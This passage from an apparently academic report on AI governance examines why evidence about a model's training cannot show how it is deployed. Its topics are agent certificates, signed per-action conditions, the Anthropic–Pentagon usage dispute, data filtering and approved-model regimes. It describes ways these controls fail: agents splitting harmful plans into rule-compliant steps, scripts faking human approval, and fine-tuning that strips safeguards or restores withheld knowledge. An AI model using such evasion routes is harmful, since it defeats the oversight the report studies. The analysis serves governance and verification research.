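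Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, explains this limit by distinguishing an agent's capabilities from its context. The agent's tools determine which actions are possible, while the conversation, the user's instructions and the agent's memories determine which it chooses. Zhou's certificate names the model and contains a hash of the tool list, and the agent loses its access if that list changes. An agent certified for writing and testing code would lose access if it acquired a web browser from a plugin marketplace. A new instruction from a user doesn't affect the hash, so the certificate remains valid from one conversation to the next. For the same reason, it contains no evidence of what the agent did in those conversations, which Zhou gets from re-running the model and from interaction logs.

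In both offices the case-handling software sends the refusals, so both would pass the same attestation check. If office B's model sent refusals itself, using a tool that office A's model lacked, attestation would reveal the difference in their tool lists.

### Signed conditions for each action

Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, puts the check at the action instead. The idea comes from the way institutions control powerful professionals. Nobody supervises a doctor's reasoning, but a prescription for a controlled drug requires a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence. In the same way, an agent could plan as it likes but would be unable to carry out certain high-risk actions on its own. It would have to follow four steps:

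1. The agent declares the action it wants to take. A program called the hub replies with a random identifier and a list of conditions.
2. The agent asks an independent service about each condition. The service signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, makes sure that no answer is missing, and applies a fixed rule to the answers.
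4. If the rule permits the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a permission for this action only. Otherwise it refuses. It logs the decision in either case, with the evidence.

In one of Salfeld-Nebgen's examples, an agent tries to release new software to customers. The testing service has to confirm that all tests passed and that they cover at least 80% of the code. The code-review service has to confirm two approvals and no unresolved comments, and a security scan must have found no serious vulnerabilities. The agent can't forge these confirmations because it doesn't have the services' keys, and it can't reuse earlier ones because they carry a different identifier.

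In the other example, an agent prescribes a controlled drug. The conditions include a clear interaction check, a valid licence and an adult patient, but none requires the licensed doctor to have approved the prescription. The hub enforces the conditions an organisation writes down, so it requires human approval only if that is one of them.

The benefits agency could require an official's signed decision that names the file, the outcome and the amount. The hub would then block office B's refusals at the end of the waiting period, rather than leaving them for an auditor to find. If the agency instead wrote a rule that accepts the absence of an objection, office B would have valid signed evidence for every refusal, and a Verifier would have to read the rule to notice that no official needs to make a decision.

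The two designs therefore settle different claims:

| Claim | Checking the agent before it runs | Signed conditions for each action |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has the documented model, tools and prompt | yes, if the computer reports them truthfully | only if this is one of the conditions |
| A person approved this email before it went out | no | yes, if approval is one of the conditions |
| A person approved every external email in March | no | yes, if in addition no email can bypass the hub |
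| The approver understood the email | no | no |

An organisation can use both the hub and a check on the tool list, and each covers a weakness of the other. The hub relies on the agent having no second way of sending email, and the check could show that it has none.

Salfeld-Nebgen has built a proof of concept and acknowledges its limits. The hub covers only the actions that the organisation has classified as high-risk. It confirms that a service signed an answer, but the answer may be false. A fact can change between the check and the action, for example if an authority revokes a licence, so expiry times have to be short. Collecting signatures takes too long for the design to suit large numbers of routine actions. An agent can also meet every formal requirement for the wrong reason, or split a harmful plan into steps that each comply with the rules.

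### Anthropic, the Pentagon and limits on use

A dispute in 2026 concerned limits that the AI company Anthropic had set on the use of its Claude models but could not check. Anthropic supplies the models to US defence and intelligence agencies. Its usage policy for the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The second prohibition is a limit on delegation because it concerns whether a machine may kill without a human decision.

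In autumn 2025, the department asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced he was designating the company a supply chain risk.

Anthropic sued, and the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the policy as "a purely contractual limit". According to the order, Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it and could not directly see how the department used the model or read its prompts. It also could not access, alter or shut down a model after deployment. The government version of Claude includes a program that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't access the scores and the program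 can't intervene. In the commercial version, safeguards detect harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes block it.

These facts come largely from statements by Anthropic, which had an interest in showing that it could not sabotage the military's systems. But the court found them undisputed, and the government had backed away from its earlier argument that the company had backdoor access. In April, Anthropic had likewise told an appeals court that it had no visibility and no "kill switch", as Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reported.

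The courts have so far disagreed about the sanctions. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington rejected Anthropic's challenge to a designation under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November.

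Whatever the outcome, Anthropic could not audit a claim that the department respected the two limits, because it could not obtain the records. Emil Michael, a senior department official, said that during the negotiations Anthropic wanted officers to call the company in real time if they needed an exception, which would have produced some records. The calls would have worked a little like Salfeld-Nebgen's hub, with Anthropic's consent as the condition, but nothing in the model would have stopped an officer who didn't call.

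Access to the prompts would have helped more with surveillance than with weapons. An inspector might recognise a request to search millions of Americans' messages as surveillance, but a request to identify a vehicle in an image can look the same whether an officer or a weapon acts on the answer. To check the limit on autonomous warfare, an inspector would need the weapon's records of who authorised each shot, or would have to trace where its firing commands can come from, as Mittelsteadt proposed for drones. The military and its contractors hold this evidence, not the company that trained the model.

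## What the cases share: why training evidence does not settle claims about use

In office A an official decides each case, while in office B the model's draft takes effect unless someone objects in time. Perfect evidence about training was the same for both offices. This was true of every method of checking training, and the reason has little to do with the methods' details.

### The same-weights argument

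Training leaves behind data, code, settings, logs, checkpoints, signatures and the finished weights. If two organisations deploy the same weights, one in a way that a rule permits and the other in a way that it forbids, this evidence is the same for both. A test that uses only this evidence, however thorough, will therefore give the same result for both, so it will either miss the violation or fail an organisation that followed the rule.

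Some tests involve chance, for example in the choice of which training segments to repeat. Their results can vary, but the probability of an alarm is still the same in both cases:

Pr(alarm | forbidden use) = Pr(alarm | permitted use)

A Verifier who is willing to accuse 5% of innocent organisations would therefore catch 5% of guilty ones. It could do just as well by ignoring E and accusing 5% of organisations at random.

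Training evidence cannot settle whether a deployment complies with a rule if and only if the rule permits some uses of the same weights and forbids others. If a rule instead bans all use of models whose training took more than a certain amount of computation, either every deployment of a given set of weights breaks it or none does, and a perfect training transcript would show which. Limits on delegation usually can't be checked this way, because they allow a model to advise but forbid the same model to decide.

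Harack and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about treaties. They say that rules on how developers create a model cannot make it behave differently in different contexts. They think such rules can shape the whole industry but are "too blunt to solve every governance problem". They mention one exception, which they call speculative: a future model so sophisticated and well understood that its training could make it follow detailed rules for each context.

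Inference transcripts help a Verifier distinguish between more deployments. Suppose office A makes three changes in a year. In March it rewrites the system prompt so that the model recommends refusal in borderline cases. In June it starts using the model for housing benefit as well. In September it adopts office B's procedure, under which drafts take effect by default. The training evidence shows none of these changes. The transcripts show the first two, because the system prompt and the application forms are part of the model's input. They don't show the third, because the model's inputs and outputs stay the same. With transcripts, a Verifier could therefore enforce a rule against using the model for housing benefit, but not a rule that only officials may refuse a claim.

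Records from the case-handling software would reveal the September change, but they would be the same whether or not officials read the drafts. Zhao and colleagues' proof about agents' logs uses the same kind of argument, with two different histories that leave the same log. A new kind of record helps check compliance with a rule if it differs between the permitted use and the forbidden one.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from the outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes how inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons they gave off, and argues that AI offers no comparable measurement that could reveal harmful behaviour in advance. Rules on delegation are even harder to verify this way. Inspectors could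 rely on a physical difference between the missiles, but Offices A and B use the same model, so no measurement of the model could distinguish one office from the other.

Some agreements survive without such a measurement. An international ban covers lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently, but it sets no limit on a laser's power or other technical features. Lamberth and Scharre (2023), in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, count the ban as a success. They also find that arms control mostly succeeds for weapons that are not especially valuable, which is not encouraging for AI.

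### Practical difficulties

Deployment is also hard to check for practical reasons. It may leave no lasting trace, can be small in scale, can change quickly, and often involves private information. Better records or more money could reduce these difficulties, but no improvement in training evidence can show how a model is used, because the same weights can be deployed in different ways.

Inference doesn't change the weights, so they hold no trace of how a model was used, but some other parts of a deployment do leave traces. *FALC* (2026), a framework for forensic investigations of AI systems, lists packaged and compressed copies of the software, hosting contracts and the payments for them, and files containing the addresses and access tokens with which a system connects to other services. An investigator who found a token for the benefits agency's payment system next to the model would learn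 that the model could start payments, which no checkpoint could show. The token would not show whether the model had started any.

Small scale is a problem for methods that look for unusual amounts of computation, but less of a problem for a Verifier who already knows which agency to inspect. Trusted facilities could protect much of the private information.

The speed of change is a problem even for ordinary commercial services. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) studied nine companies that offer their own models through an API, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. Seven publish numerical results of safety tests, and all nine give their models dated or numbered names. But none publishes enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering customers is the one the company tested. Only two publish a central list of which dated version each general name currently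 refers to. DeepSeek has offered "deepseek-chat" since May 2024 but has replaced the model behind that name several times.

Abraham and Bucknall used only public documents and ordinary API access, so a regulator with legal powers might learn more. But the regulator would have to compare many details of the tested system and the running one. *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), which deals with software built by AI agents, requires the two to match in source code, model version, instructions, retrieval settings, tools, runtime settings and environment. Matching files are necessary but not sufficient. A test result also stops counting as evidence if the developer reuses it after a change the test didn't cover.

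### Comparing the methods

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a framework for robots, warns that a correct claim about a deployed system can become outdated without any visible failure. The possible causes it lists include software updates and new tools, tasks, users and policies on authority. A true claim about how a set of weights was trained, by contrast, stays true even if no one uses those weights anymore.

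The table assumes that each method works perfectly.

| What the Verifier checks | Evidence that remains | When it goes out of date | What it says about delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps, with proof-of-learning | checkpoints, data hashes, settings | when the operator switches to other weights | nothing |
| Use of chips for training, with transcripts and snapshots | hashes from the chips, training transcripts | at the end of the monitoring period | nothing |
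| Descent, with a fingerprint | a similarity score | when the operator switches to another model | nothing |
| Origin, with a provenance record | signed statements and file hashes | when someone alters the files | nothing, unless the record also covers the approval rule |
| Behaviour, with test tasks | a sample of answers | when the provider changes the model or its settings | nothing about who acts on the answers |
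| Inference, with recording and re-running | hashes and stored transcripts | never for recorded answers, but it doesn't cover later ones | what the model drafted, but not who made it final |
| An agent's set-up, before it runs | a signed list of model, prompt and tools | at the next change to any of them | which actions the agent could take |
| An agent's actions and approvals | logs from several systems | at the end of the period they cover | who approved each action, but not whether they understood it |
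| A weapon's firing controls | an inspection report | at the next change to hardware or software | whether AI on board can give the order to fire |

Even the first four methods give different amounts of information. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out that a checkpoint's hash identifies the file but does not show how it was produced, which proof-of-learning can check.

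The last three methods do give information about delegation, and none of them needs evidence about training.

### When the model changes after the inspection

Harack and colleagues describe a "software update problem" for drones and other mobile devices. Inspectors might confirm that a drone contains an approved model, but its owner could install a different one the next day. The training evidence would still be correct, but it would apply to a model that is no longer in the drone. Lamberth and Scharre consider any software-based military capability challenging to verify. They suggest intrusive inspections, limits on computing hardware, or rules on externally visible features such as size and payload.

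Harack and colleagues consider several ways to keep the approved model in place:

- The device could report the fingerprint of the model it has loaded. Inspectors would probably need physical access to read it, and the owner would have to encrypt the model in case an enemy captured the device.
- The chip could refuse to run any model without a licence. No reliable licensing system for chips exists yet.
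- The manufacturer could tie the model to the device so that the device can't run another model and the model can't run elsewhere. This would also rule out updates, which armed forces make often.

All of these depend on hardware that nobody is known to have built. Mittelsteadt suggests anti-tamper techniques for a related purpose, to stop anyone from changing, after an inspection, what the AI can control.

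A less speculative approach is to limit the hardware. If a drone has too little memory, computing power or electricity for full autonomy, a software update can't supply them. The owner would have to rebuild the drone, and a later inspection or captured wreckage might reveal the change. But inspectors would have to learn details of the design that could help an enemy develop countermeasures, so Harack and colleagues doubt states would agree.

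Even if one of these methods works and the approved model stays in the drone, the same-weights argument applies in full, because the owner can use that model in different ways. A chip could enforce very simple rules on use, much as consumer satellite-navigation receivers shut down above certain speeds or altitudes to prevent their use in missiles. But few armies would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. The device could instead keep a log, and its owner could send hashes of the log to the Verifier every day or week and reveal the contents after the war. This might deter some violations, but the Verifier would learn of any that occurred years late.

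Even a weapon that always waits for an outside command may not be under human control. Mittelsteadt's inspectors would approve a drone only if every firing command comes from a human, but as Harack and colleagues point out, the command could come from a remote automated system. An inspector examining the drone could see a radio receiver and confirm that its onboard AI cannot fire by itself, but could not see whether a soldier or a computer was operating the transmitter.

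The inspection would still be useful, because a weapon that needs a remote command has to stay in contact with its base. This limits its range and lets an enemy jam the signal, though some drones avoid jamming by trailing a fibre-optic cable. To find out who gives the commands, inspectors would also have to visit the base. The benefits agency could use the same trick. Its software might wait for an official's entry in every case, while a script logs in under the official's name and enters whatever the model has drafted.

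### Models that nobody trains

Controlling which models are created can limit how models are used, because nobody can delegate a decision to a model that doesn't exist. Harack and colleagues suggest that strict control over the creation of models could prevent models above a certain size, or models with strong abilities relating to chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. It could also prevent uncontrolled copies of important models, which would make their later use easier to govern.

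States may also find such rules easier to accept. Judging from past treaties, Harack and colleagues expect states to resist detailed checks on how they use finished weapons, but to be somewhat more willing to limit what they build in peacetime. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans have generally held up better in war than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. A rule that lets AI advise but not decide is of the less successful kind.

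Control over training therefore works for rules that forbid an ability altogether. If no developer may create a model that can design a pathogen, no user can ask such a model for advice or let it run the laboratory, so the Verifier doesn't need to tell these uses apart.

Preventing a use by never training a suitable model doesn't work for the benefits agency, because office B's model writes the same draft as office A's and needs no additional ability. To keep models from refusing claims this way, a government would have to give up the drafts in office A as well, along with most other language models, since any good one can write such a letter.

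### Knowledge left out of training

Instead of banning a general model, a government could require developers to leave certain knowledge out of it. In 2025 this seemed to work much better than earlier safeguards. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion weights, some of them on data filtered to remove texts related to biological threats. The filtering used less than 1% as much computation as the training. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on tests of the removed subject but as well as the others on unrelated tests.

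Someone who downloads such a model can try to teach it the missing knowledge by fine-tuning. Earlier safeguards, which developers added after the main training, usually failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of text on the subject.

They concede that this is not a lot of fine-tuning. Someone able to do a hundred steps could probably do thousands more at little extra cost. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), some of them at the UK AI Security Institute, describe a similar experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made these models worse at tasks involving viruses, and the effect grew with the size of the model. But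 fine-tuning restored the lost performance, at an estimated computing cost of only about $80 even for the largest model, which has 3 billion weights.

The low prices apply only if the attacker already has suitable data, and getting it may be the harder part. O'Brien and colleagues used fairly harmless research material related to biological threats, and even that cost its makers more than $200,000, including the accompanying tests. Dangerous data could be harder to obtain.

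Two papers from late 2026 give conflicting evidence on how hard it is to restore knowledge withheld during training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, actively suppressed a subject during the main training instead of only leaving it out, using medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much fine-tuning text to match an unfiltered model as it did after filtering alone. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, prove that the absence of information does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, and report that the advantage of O'Brien and colleagues' filtered model could disappear in their tests. On this evidence, leaving knowledge out makes misuse harder, but a Verifier can't treat it as a guarantee.

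A user may not even need to change the weights. O'Brien and colleagues gave their models 1,000 questions together with a passage that contained the answer, and the filtered models did well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) likewise warns that a model trained without a dangerous ability may acquire it through tools such as online search. Whether the model has those tools depends on the deployment, so a record of its training would be the same either way. (If the answer is that easy to find, as O'Brien and colleagues note, people could look it up themselves, and the model would add little.)

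Filtering training data can support rules against spreading rare scientific or technical knowledge, at least for a time and against users with few resources. It does much less to support rules on delegation. A model needs only the application and the law to refuse a disability benefit, and both are in its input or on the internet. Even if a developer had left out all texts about benefits, the agency could fine-tune the model on its own old decisions.

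### Models trained to refuse a role

A developer could also train a model to refuse certain roles, such as making the final decision on a benefits claim or ordering a weapon to fire. This seems closer to a limit on delegation because it concerns what the model will do rather than what it knows.

Such training is a less durable safeguard than missing knowledge. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes from recent studies that data filtering can durably limit a model's knowledge of whole fields of science or engineering, but not tendencies such as producing toxic text or complying with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise knowledge comes from a small number of documents that a developer can remove, whereas a tendency doesn't depend on particular facts.

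According to Casper and colleagues, enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can at most make them burdensome to remove. People have already fine-tuned thousands of published text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Users can also switch off any separate filter that comes with a published model.

Harack and colleagues discuss research on models that would be about as expensive to fine-tune as to train from scratch. The research has had some early success, but users could not fix hazards they discovered in such a model, and testers could no longer use fine-tuning to reveal its hidden abilities.

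If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, users have fewer ways to remove the training. But the model still has no information about how its drafts are used beyond what its input contains. Office B could state in the prompt that an official will review every draft, and the model would then have no more reason to refuse than in office A. Even a model that always refused to make final decisions would still write drafts, which are all office B needs.

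Training a model to refuse is more useful when the role is visible to the model. For example, an operator might connect the model directly to a tool that fires a weapon, or state in the system prompt that nobody will check its decisions. A model that refused in these cases could stop a careless operator, or an honest one who didn't know the rule, but it could not give a Verifier evidence against an operator willing to lie to the model.

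### Allowing only approved models to run

Evidence about training would have consequences for deployment if a regulator approved models on the basis of their training and required data centres to run no others. A Verifier could check compliance using the model fingerprints that Harack and colleagues propose. They think governments could control enough specialised inference chips to keep unapproved models from running on a large scale, because only a few companies supply these chips. More speculatively, web browsers could check a certificate for every AI service, as they now do for secure websites.

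The Verifier also has to know that no other model ran on the same chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests adding up signed receipts for every job and comparing the total with the data centre's capacity. A data centre with 1,000 chips has 24,000 chip-hours a day. If the receipts for approved models account for 23,900 of these, 100 are unexplained. That is far too little for a large training run but enough to write more than a year's worth of drafts for the benefits agency.

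This approach can support an important group of deployment rules. Baker and colleagues, who make the most detailed case that much of deployment is verifiable, give the example of a treaty that requires tests of how much a new model would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the risk appeared unmanageable, the developer would have to reduce it and show this in further tests before deploying the model widely. A Verifier could check that the tested weights are the ones now running, that the results were acceptable and that deployment began afterwards. Baker and colleagues add that someone still has to judge whether passing the tests makes the model safe enough, since verification shows only that it passed.

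Approval is harder to enforce outside monitored data centres. Harack and colleagues consider strictly controlling every copy of a model and banning unknown models from running on regulated hardware, but they suspect that the wide use of published models may make this impractical.

The approval would cover the model in both of the agency's offices, provided it ran within the monitored data centres. The regulator would still have to inspect the case-handling software to find out whether refusals were held for an official.
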